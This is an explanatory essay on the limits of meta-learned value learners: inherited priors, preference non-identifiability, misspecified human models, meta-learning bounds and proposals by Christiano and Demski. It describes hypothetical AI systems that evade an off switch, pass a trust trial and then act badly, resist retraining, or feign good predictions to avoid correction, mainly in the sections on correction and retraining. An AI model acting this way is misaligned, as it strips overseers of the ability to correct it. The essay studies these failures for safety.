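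Melnychuk and colleagues write that data do not overwrite this prior even asymptotically. Depending on the prior, this can mean that the bias never disappears, or that it disappears more slowly than the learner's uncertainty. If the bias shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ and the margin of uncertainty like $n^{-1/2}$, for example, the bias is about three times the margin after 100 cases and ten times after 10,000. The estimate improves, but the true effect falls further outside the network's range of plausible values, relative to the width of that range. The researchers think a wide enough prior can prevent permanent bias, but they cannot rule out the slowly shrinking kind in existing networks.

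Their remedy adds a correction to the estimated effect:

$$\text{average of}\quad \frac{A-\pi(X)}{\pi(X)\,(1-\pi(X))}\,\big(Y-\mu_A(X)\big)$$

$A$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, $\pi(X)$ is the estimated probability that a patient with characteristics $X$ gets the treatment, and $Y-\mu_A(X)$ is the error in the predicted outcome. If only a tenth of mild cases get the drug, the error for each treated mild case counts ten times. In theory, this removes the prior's influence in large samples, but a quantity that had to shrink with more data began to grow again beyond about 5,000 cases because the network's estimates were inaccurate for treatment probabilities close to 0 or 1.

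A wider prior can also slow learning. Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference*, show that even a perfectly trained network can learn a treatment effect slowly, and that a more diverse prior can make it slower. They build a correction into the training, so users don't have to apply it.

The correction works because the records show who tends to get treated. A value learner would need similar information about when people fail to choose what they want, which their choices don't provide.

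### Separating what people want from how they err

A learner watching a person repeatedly choose between A and B might consider two hypotheses. Under the first, the person wants A and chooses rightly 80% of the time. Under the second, the person wants B and chooses wrongly 80% of the time. Both predict A with probability 0.8, so more choices improve the learner's estimate of the 80% but provide no evidence about which option the person wants. If the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, they are still 9 to 1 after a thousand choices.

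Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The learner knows the person's behaviour $\pi$ exactly in every situation and looks for a pair with $p(R)=\pi$. Every reward function has such a planner, because a planner can ignore its input and always return $\pi$. Without further assumptions, whatever the learner then does for the person, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the behaviour.

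One might hope that a preference for simple explanations would exclude such contrived planners, as it does for the no-free-lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they find that it does not help. Three pairs are about as simple as any that fit. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do and is therefore perfectly rational. The third reverses both parts of the second. In fact, any pair has a reversed twin:

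$$(-p)(-R)=p(R),\qquad\text{where}\quad (-p)(R)=p(-R)$$

The twin describes someone who wants the opposite of what the original person wants, and who always plans to get the opposite of what they themselves want. Its description needs only two extra minus signs, so a preference for simplicity hardly distinguishes the two.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the three contrived ones, because it has to include the details of human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would need many facts of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it, and their measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language.

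They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't provide these. People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. A meta-trained value learner gets its own from its training data. The exact flight assistant, for example, assigned zero probability to the possibility that a person usually chooses wrongly. It would be certain where a learner that allowed for this possibility stayed at 9 to 1, and no booking could show that its certainty was unjustified.

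More varied data resolve some ambiguities. Consider a case where fetching a pan is the only good first step towards pasta and one of two equally good first steps towards soup. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that after such an action, the belief in the true goal stays below 1 however rational the person is. If the two dishes were equally likely beforehand, fetching the pan would make pasta only twice as likely as soup. The next ingredient would probably show which dish the person is making, but no situation distinguishes a reward function from its reversed version.

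### Learning people's errors across tasks

If a person makes the same kind of mistake in many tasks, a learner might be able to infer it from those tasks together. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tests this idea. In its example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. A learner that allows only for random mistakes cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late.

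The researchers had to assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This was not enough, because the reversed twin plans consistently too, so they also assumed either that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents in small grid worlds. Some underestimated the risk of slipping into a bad square or gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one, and half of the 12 also acted with random noise. A neural network learned to imitate an agent's planning, and gradient descent then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the agent's behaviour. The score was the percentage of the maximum reward earned by planning with the inferred rewards. The network averaged 89.5% when it was given the rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 worlds, and 86.4% when it was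 given none but had first learned to imitate an optimal agent. A network that modelled every demonstrator as noisily rational scored 79.7%, and one that modelled them all as optimal scored 67.0%.

The start from an optimal agent turned out to be essential. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator when the network knew no rewards:

| How planner and rewards were learned | Reward earned | Actions predicted correctly in new worlds |
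|---|---|---|
| In turns, starting from an optimal planner | 86.2% | 62.8% |
| In turns, without that start | −4.2% | 63.0% |
| Together, starting from an optimal planner | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Together, without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Without the assumption of near-optimality, the network predicted behaviour at least as well but learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. A developer who tested these networks only on how well they predict people's choices would have picked the one without this assumption. The 2.6% figure is identical for all 12 demonstrators, which is odd for separate experiments, but the version trained in turns shows the same pattern.

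Shah and colleagues were disappointed with their method because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. An exact planner that assumed an optimal demonstrator earned between 87.5% and 98.9% with the five agents that were biased but not noisy, and beat the learned planners on each. With an unbiased but noisy agent, it earned only 8.7%, while the network with known rewards earned 91.4%. Ignoring the biases therefore lost little reward, but ignoring the noise could lose most of it. They suggest using meta-learning to acquire a prior over planners, in which case the model of the human would also be inherited from training tasks.

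### How wrong can the human model be?

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) says that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of all error, so it matters how quickly errors in the model turn into errors about what people want.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed human model can produce a large error in the inferred reward, for any set of demonstrations. But this worst case requires a person to deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which real people are unlikely to do.

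Their second result excludes such cases by assuming that behaviour depends smoothly on the reward. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. The technical name for the condition is strong log-concavity, with a constant $c$ that measures its strength. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the person's behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model, then

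$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The right-hand side averages the model's error over the situations $s$ that the person encounters. A better human model therefore guarantees a smaller error in the reward, at least eventually. The number of demonstrations does not appear in the bound, so collecting more does not improve the guarantee.

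The guarantee can also be very weak. Hong and colleagues bound the KL term for people who discount the future more than the model assumes. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.9, that bound is 720 nats, which rules out almost nothing.

The experiments are more encouraging. In simulated grid worlds and a moon-landing game, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model came closer to these people's behaviour, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. But the unknown reward in each test was a single number, and the theory assumes that the data identify the true reward, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann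 show can fail.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies learners that are wrong about which options a person had. For example, a shopper may buy a product in flashy packaging because they could not judge a cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't know this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the best available choice for the worst and moves towards the opposite of what the person wants. Other mistakes do much less damage, so a designer who has to guess could try to err in the safer direction.

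Irrational behaviour can even be informative if the learner knows what kind it is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever they want, so the learner can infer nothing from their path. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so the learner can infer where that reward is.

### When the learner has no reason to accept correction

A person can also give feedback by telling the system to stop. Earlier theorems had shown that a system unsure of what people want has a reason to obey, because the instruction is evidence about what they want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that this reason can disappear if the system's assumptions contain an error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, models a person and a machine that both pursue the person's goals, which only the person knows.)

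In Carey's example, a risky action is worth $2-52\theta$ to the person and a safe one is worth 1. The person knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and the system assigns each value a probability of 0.5. With probability 0.1, a programming mistake has replaced the minus sign with a plus. A working system follows the person's advice about $\theta$. A faulty system calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it chooses that action whatever it learns about $\theta$. When $\theta$ is 1 and the sign is wrong, which happens 5% of the time, the person loses 50. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average result is $0.5\times2+0.45\times1-0.05\times50=-1.05$.

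An off switch does not help if the system can ignore it, because the faulty system rates continuing above shutting down. If designers force the system to obey the switch, the person can get an average of 0.9 by always ordering the safe action and then switching off any system that disobeys. But the faulty system will avoid the switch if it can. Rewarding the system for shutting down also fails, because a working system then shuts itself down to get the reward.

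The earlier theorems do not cover this case because they assume that the system's beliefs about $\theta$ are correct. Carey's system can revise those beliefs, but not the formula that determines how they affect its actions. The inherited human model could play the same role in a meta-learned value learner. Feedback would change what the learner thinks a person wants, but not how it interprets feedback. Carey chose a drastic error and convenient numbers, so the example shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is likely.

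Checking predictions would not always reveal the fault. One proposal has the system obey for a trial period and act on its own only if its model has predicted the person's orders well. Carey describes a system that cannot tell a good action from a bad one. It predicts every order, passes the test, and then performs the bad action. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so it works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

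### Evidence other than choices

Besides making choices, people say what they want, state principles, and explain that they clicked on the wrong thing or that the learner is asking the wrong question. Such evidence can distinguish between hypotheses that choices alone cannot. If the person in the 9-to-1 example says "I keep picking A by mistake", most listeners would change their minds.

Speech is also behaviour, and the reversed twin can fit it too, if people misreport their wishes as consistently as they act against them. What people say therefore helps only if the learner assumes that it is usually sincere and informed. That seems a mild assumption, and a value learner trained on human text or on people's corrections may well acquire it. But no number of statements can establish that statements are reliable, so the assumption has to come from the training or the designer.

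Another possibility is to examine how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want to win money and believe her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe his cards are better. Either way she stays in, but in the first case her decision depends on her cards and in the second on Bob's behaviour. Someone who could inspect her decision procedure could tell the two apart if they knew what its parts stood for, which is still hard to work out for a human brain.

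Mild assumptions about behaviour can also be enough. A learner that assumes people choose rightly more often than not will settle the 9-to-1 example in favour of A. Shah and colleagues' results suggest that such an assumption can help a lot, since the same network went from −4.2% to 86.2% of the possible reward when it started from a near-optimal planner. For most everyday choices, the assumption is probably close enough to the truth that the remaining errors don't matter.

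The assumption that people's choices show what they want fails for people who regularly act against their own wishes. Someone who wants to stop smoking may still smoke at four out of five opportunities. A learner that makes this assumption will infer that the person wants to smoke, and each new cigarette will increase its confidence. If the person says they want to quit, the learner has to weigh that statement against the smoking, using weights inherited from its training. More observations of the person smoking would not show whether those weights are right.

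## Can a value learner revise the prior it was given?

A learner can revise its prior if it has a hyperprior, which assigns probabilities to several possible priors. Suppose all of a learner's coins come from one of two mints, but the learner doesn't know which. Mint one makes equal numbers of coins with a 0.3 and a 0.7 probability of heads. Mint two makes coins whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The learner starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of mint one.

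The first coin lands heads in 19 of 20 tosses. For a coin from mint two, every number of heads from 0 to 20 is equally likely, so 19 heads has a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. For a coin from mint one, the probability is 0.34%. The result is about 14 times as likely under mint two, but mint one is still more probable, by 99 to 14. After a second coin with the same record, mint two is more probable by about 2 to 1. The learner's forecast of heads for the next toss is 0.73 after the first coin and 0.84 after the second, while a learner whose prior included only mint one would stay at 0.7.

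The exact starting odds make only a modest difference. At 9,999 to 1 against mint two, the learner would need four such coins instead of two. But it cannot infer a mint that its hyperprior leaves out. Suppose the coins come from a third mint, whose coins strictly alternate between heads and tails. Each coin gives ten heads in 20 tosses, which favours mint two by about 1.5 to 1. After twenty of these coins, the learner favours mint two by about 60 to 1 and still forecasts a 50% chance of heads on a toss whose result is certain.

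For a value learner, the mints are populations of people. In the earlier example, only 0.1% of the training users preferred short answers, so a new user had to choose the short answer five times in a row before the learner predicted that preference. Suppose the learner also gives a 1% probability to a population in which 30% prefer short answers. Each user who clearly prefers short answers favours that population by 300 to 1, and each one who clearly prefers long answers counts against it by about 1.4 to 1. After ten users, three of whom prefer short answers, the odds are more than 20,000 to 1 for the 30% population. The learner then needs only one short choice from the next user to predict a preference for short answers. The first people with the uncommon preference still have to provide the evidence, so the benefit goes to later users.

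### How many tasks does it take to learn a bias?

The standard theory comes from the computer scientist Jonathan Baxter. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, represents a bias as a hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$, the set of functions that a learner will consider. The learner receives a family of such spaces and $m$ examples from each of $n$ tasks, and looks for a space that contains a good solution to every task. The quality of a space is its lowest achievable error $\mathrm{er}_P(h)$ on a task $P$, averaged over the task distribution $Q$:

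$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H})=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim Q}\Big[\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\mathrm{er}_P(h)\Big]$$

Baxter proves that with enough tasks and examples, the error on the training tasks is a reliable guide to this average for every space in the family. He applies the result to a neural network that computes $k$ features of its input, using $W$ weights shared by all tasks, and then combines the features differently for each task. For a given accuracy, the number of examples needed per task grows roughly in proportion to

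$$k+\frac{W}{n}$$

With 10 features and 10,000 shared weights, this expression is 10,010 for a single task, 110 for 100 tasks and 11 for 10,000 tasks. The examples needed to find the features are spread across all the tasks, so with enough tasks, each one needs only enough examples to learn how to combine the features.

For an error margin of 0.1, the guarantee in Baxter's general theorem requires more than 50,000 tasks with at least 6,400 examples each, however simple the family of spaces. These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, and practical systems can work with far fewer. Hejna and Sadigh's reward model, for instance, transferred to new robot tasks after training on ten.

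*Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, a chapter that Baxter wrote around 1997, gives a Bayesian version with a hyperprior. If each task has $a$ parameters of its own and all tasks share another $b$, the learner's total extra loss per task after $m$ observations is approximately

$$\frac{\log m}{2}\Big(a+\frac{b}{n}\Big)$$

A learner that knew the true prior from the start would have the same loss without the $b/n$ term. More tasks can therefore make the extra loss from starting with the wrong prior arbitrarily small, provided that the hyperprior includes the true one. Baxter acknowledges that a bias learner remains "fundamentally limited by the possible choices of bias available", but he argues that the higher-level assumption can be much weaker. A designer has to assume that a small set of useful features exists, but doesn't have to know what they are.

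Baxter's guarantee also covers only the average error over tasks. If that average is 2%, up to 4% of tasks could still have an error of 50%, which is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. If each task corresponds to one person, a small group of people could get useless predictions even though the guarantee holds.

Later work often uses PAC-Bayes bounds, where the designer picks a distribution over priors (the hyperprior) in advance and meta-training revises it into a hyper-posterior. *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory* (Amit and Meir, 2017) bounds the error on new tasks by the error on the training tasks plus two kinds of penalty, one that shrinks with more tasks and one that shrinks with more examples of each task. Such a bound holds even if the hyperprior is poor, but it weakens the further meta-training has to move from the hyperprior.

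Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, give a related bound for methods like MAML that score each task on separate test data. The average gap between the loss on training tasks and on new tasks is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\,I(U;Z)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the loss can vary (1/4 is enough for losses between 0 and 1). $I(U;Z)$ is the mutual information between the learned bias $U$ and the training data $Z$, which measures how much the bias depends on the training tasks. If the mutual information is 50 nats, the bound is 0.16 for 1,000 tasks and 0.08 for 4,000. A bias that depends more on the details of its training tasks therefore needs more tasks for the same guarantee.

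People still make the top-level choices. *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning* (2022) sets the hyperprior by hand and considers only Gaussian hyper-posteriors with the same variance in every direction. *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (2024) extends the theory from distributions over priors to distributions over whole learning algorithms, but somebody still has to specify which algorithms to include. All of these results also assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so they give no guarantee for a value learner that trains on one population and then serves another.

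### Supplying the prior in the input

A prior-data fitted network stores its prior in its weights, so changing the prior normally means retraining the network. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) puts the prior in the input instead. In most of the experiments, the input begins with 20 small datasets from related tasks, each marked as prior information. The dataset of interest comes last, and a transformer predicts its labels one at a time.

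For each training sequence, the researchers drew a new prior, used it to generate all 21 tasks, and scored only the predictions on the last one. To do well, the transformer has to infer the prior from the first 20 tasks and apply it to the last, as a Bayesian learner with a hyperprior would.

In one experiment, each task was a list of eight weights that determined the probabilities of yes-or-no labels. The weights came from a bell curve with centre $\mu$. The table gives the KL divergence, in thousandths of a nat, from the forecasts of a Bayesian reference that knew $\mu$, when the last dataset had 20 examples. The hierarchical sampler is a slow conventional method that had the same 20 datasets and the correct model. Its hyperprior covered $\mu$ from −8 to 8, the range Zhu and colleagues used for meta-training.

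| Method | $\mu=0$ | $\mu=8$ | $\mu=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with prior datasets | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Transformer without them | 12.6 | 37.0 | 62.7 |
| Hierarchical sampler | 2.2 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

At $\mu=10$, outside the range, the transformer with prior datasets did better than the sampler, whose hyperprior rules out that value. A network that only approximates a hyperprior can apparently generalize slightly beyond it. The transformer also correctly used the earlier datasets as evidence about the prior. When the researchers kept the last dataset fixed and changed only the earlier ones, its forecasts were much closer to those of a Bayesian with the new prior than to those of a learner that treated all the data as one task.

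They then tested priors in which extreme weights were more common. A transformer trained on priors with few extreme weights handled a moderate increase in them. It did much worse on priors so spread out that their mean is undefined, unless meta-training had included similar enough priors. The sampler's errors followed nearly the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues conclude that extrapolation beyond the training priors is possible but "fundamentally bounded".

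Prior datasets can also do harm. In a test on air temperatures in Central Europe, two prior datasets from the same area at other times improved the forecasts when training covered all of 2019, and the improvement carried over to 2020. But when training covered only the first half of 2019 and testing covered the second half, the mean squared error was 0.007 without the prior datasets and 1.254 with them, on a scale where the training temperatures have a variance of 1. The prior datasets had still helped on validation data from the last two weeks of June, so a developer who relied on that check would have kept them.

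Correct evidence about the prior can make predictions worse if there is more of it than in meta-training. A transformer trained with up to ten prior datasets had a divergence of 0.0014 nats when given ten and 0.032 nats when given twenty, while the sampler did slightly better with twenty. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of this to the unfamiliar length of the input. A value learner with the same weakness could get worse as it received records from more people.

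The input thus changes the prior, but the weights still determine how the transformer turns prior datasets into a prior. Different people may control the input and the weights. The user, the company that runs the service, or an outsider who manages to insert data could write the input, and whoever does can change the prior immediately for a single user and change it back later. The researchers suggest that a medical system could use the records of similar patients as the prior for a new patient, in which case somebody has to decide which patients count as similar. Changing the weights requires access to them and affects everyone who uses the model. Such a change is also harder to inspect than a list of datasets, which a person can read.

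### Taking the prior from people's judgement

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a way to replace more of a network's prior with human judgement. He objects that an ordinary network's prior depends on technical details, such as whether training favours small weights or solutions that gradient descent finds easily. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a forum post about the proposal, summarises two reasons he has given for treating this as a safety problem. When people can't check an answer, a network may learn to give the one that will look best to them, because this is simpler than finding the true one. A network might also acquire goals of its own and predict well only while poor predictions would get it corrected. Both arguments rely on an informal idea of which solutions are simple for a network.

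Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, begins with a large dataset $D$ of past cases and a set of new questions that may be quite different. Since nobody can read all of $D$, a text $Z$ has to hold the lessons from it, for instance as a few pages of background assumptions and rules of thumb. People judge how plausible $Z$ is in itself. They also predict individual cases on the assumption that $Z$ is true, and a network $f$ learns to imitate these predictions. A search then looks for the text with the highest value of

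$$\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log f(y\mid x,Z)$$

This is Bayes' rule with people's judgements as the prior. Suppose people consider one text nine times as plausible as another, but in each of ten past cases, readers of the less plausible text give the actual outcome a probability of 60%, and readers of the other give it 40%. The posterior odds then favour the less plausible text by $1.5^{10}/9$, or about 6 to 1. People use that text to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns from their answers to answer the rest.

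In a value learner, $Z$ could include a model of human behavior, such as "people often click on whatever comes first". Choices alone can't rule out the hypothesis that everyone wants the opposite of what they choose, but people could reject it. The scheme can therefore include assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and people can read and dispute them. However, the assumptions would come from whoever rated the texts, who may have little in common with the system's users.

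Readers of the post asked whether the network's own prior would return at the next level. One of them, ESRogs, pointed out that the network that imitates people has a strange prior too. Christiano replied that this network trains on a random sample of the questions it will later answer, and that neural networks work well in such conditions. Another reader, wangscarpet, objected that two architectures trained on the same sample would still answer some questions differently, and that this difference must come from the architecture. Christiano and wangscarpet both have a point, because a large enough random sample can make the average error small, but the architecture still influences which errors remain.

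Rare errors may be the most dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a network that trains on $N$ answers, then answers $10N$ further questions, and gives a catastrophic answer with probability $1/(10N)$ each time. This network has a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that his method limits only the average error and that rare failures need a separate solution. A later commenter, Chantiel, doubted that a search run by a network with an unsafe prior could produce a safe one.

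The size of $Z$ is another difficulty. To compete with an ordinary network, $Z$ would have to contain everything useful that such a network learns from $D$. Christiano suggested that a second network could produce parts of an enormous text on demand, while AI systems debated its implications in front of a person. He later moved away from this idea, and wrote that $Z$ would probably have to look much like a network's weights and that his proposal might be "just a reframing of the original problem". *Notes on Learning the Prior* also quotes Beth Barnes, who has written about the idea, as saying that none of the versions so far seemed likely to work, although the direction seemed right to her.

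### Feedback at every level

In Christiano's scheme, people judge texts and predictions, but the designers decide how the system uses those judgements. In his 2020 research agenda, Learning Normativity, Abram Demski proposes that people should be able to correct that use as well. He starts from the view that no feedback or loss function is perfect, so people should be able to say that an answer was wrong, that an earlier rating was a mistake, or that the system reached a good answer by bad reasoning. They should also be able to correct how the system interprets such comments.

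This creates an endless series of levels, and people can comment on only a few of them. Demski proposes that the system carry lessons from one level to the others. A preference for simple explanations, for example, may be useful at all of them. The agenda describes what such a system should do but does not include a tested one. Carrying lessons between levels requires an assumption about how the levels resemble one another. People could give feedback on that assumption too, but the system would need some rule for learning from the feedback.

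### Does the regress matter?

Every real system has a highest level that it did not learn from data. A hyperprior doesn't change this, because we can always combine it with the priors below it into a single, wider prior:

$$P(D)=\sum_{\pi} h(\pi)\,P_\pi(D)$$

Here $h(\pi)$ is the probability the hyperprior gives to prior $\pi$, and $P_\pi(D)$ is the probability of the data under that prior. The learner with two mints is a learner with one prior over whole collections of coins. Adding a level helps if it widens the support or lets the learner use what it learned from one task on the next.

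The regress always leaves some assumption in place, but that assumption need not matter much. If all the coins come from mint two, a learner that knows only mint one loses about 0.95 bits per 20-toss coin on average, compared with a learner that knows the right mint. Over 1,000 coins, that is about 950 bits. For the learner that starts at 99 to 1 against mint two, the bound from Ortega and colleagues limits the total loss to $\log_2(1/0.01)$, or about 6.6 bits. A further level that gave the right hyperprior a probability of only 1% would add at most another 6.6 bits, however many coins there are.

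This reply works if the highest level gives some probability to the truth, many tasks share what the learner has to find out, the learner can infer it from the data, and early mistakes are tolerable. Film recommendation probably meets these conditions, because the system sees many users and a bad suggestion does little damage. A system that makes irreversible medical or financial decisions may not get the chance to learn from its first mistakes.

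Evidence also becomes scarcer at higher levels. A value learner might have data on hundreds of choices from each of thousands of people, but from only a handful of distinct populations. It can learn a lot about the people in each population and still have little evidence about how the next population will differ. For a new population, the hyperprior can therefore matter as much as an ordinary prior does for a new user.

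Adding levels to the prior does not help when two explanations predict the same behaviour. If a learner can't use choices to distinguish people who want A from people who want B but usually choose wrongly, it can't use them to estimate how common the second group is either, so its hyperprior over that share would not change. The learner that mistook the effect of a website's order for a preference can detect its mistake from people's choices if its hyperprior includes order effects and the website sometimes lists A first.

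These calculations assume exact Bayesian updates. A trained network may depart from them in ways that depend on its architecture and meta-training objective, as the game-board experiments showed, so a designer can't be sure the network has the intended hyperprior.

### Would a learner accept a new update rule?

Retraining can correct a learner's assumptions even when its hyperprior excludes the right ones. But a capable learner might predict the effects of retraining, and it would evaluate them with its current assumptions. A Bayesian forecaster scored by log loss expects that replacing its forecast $p$ with another forecast $q$ would increase its loss by $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is never negative. It therefore never expects a different prior to improve its forecasts.

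Evidence against the old prior can even make replacing it look worse. After one head, the two-coin learner gives heads a probability of 0.58 on the next toss, and a learner with a uniform prior gives it 0.67. By the two-coin learner's forecast, switching to the uniform prior would add 0.02 bits to the expected log loss on that toss. After 19 heads in 20 tosses, the forecasts are 0.70 and 0.91, and the expected increase is 0.25 bits. A learner with both mints in its hyperprior would have moved towards the wider prior without retraining, but it would make the same kind of error about the alternating coins.

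A learner that expects a loss from retraining will resist it only if it can plan, has some influence over its own training, and pursues a goal that extends past the change. A network that only outputs forecasts, for example, cannot prevent a change to its weights. A value learner that acts on people's behalf for months could meet all three conditions. If it is confident in its model of people, it may conclude that the new rule would lead it to serve them worse, and so oppose the change for their sake.

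A value learner would have a reason to accept a request to revise its prior if it treated the request as evidence that its assumptions are wrong. To do so, it must have a hyperprior that allows for such errors, and it must give people's corrections enough weight. Carey's faulty system did not meet the first condition.

Designers could make a value learner more likely to accept a new prior by meta-training it on episodes in which people replace its prior partway through and scoring it under the new one. Zhu and colleagues' transformer was trained in a similar but simpler way, with meta-training rewarding good predictions under whichever prior the input indicated. But a learner trained this way might accept only the kinds of change that appeared in training. Carey's advice about a separately verified shutdown module therefore applies to retraining too, because retraining should work whether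 or not the learner expects the change to be an improvement.
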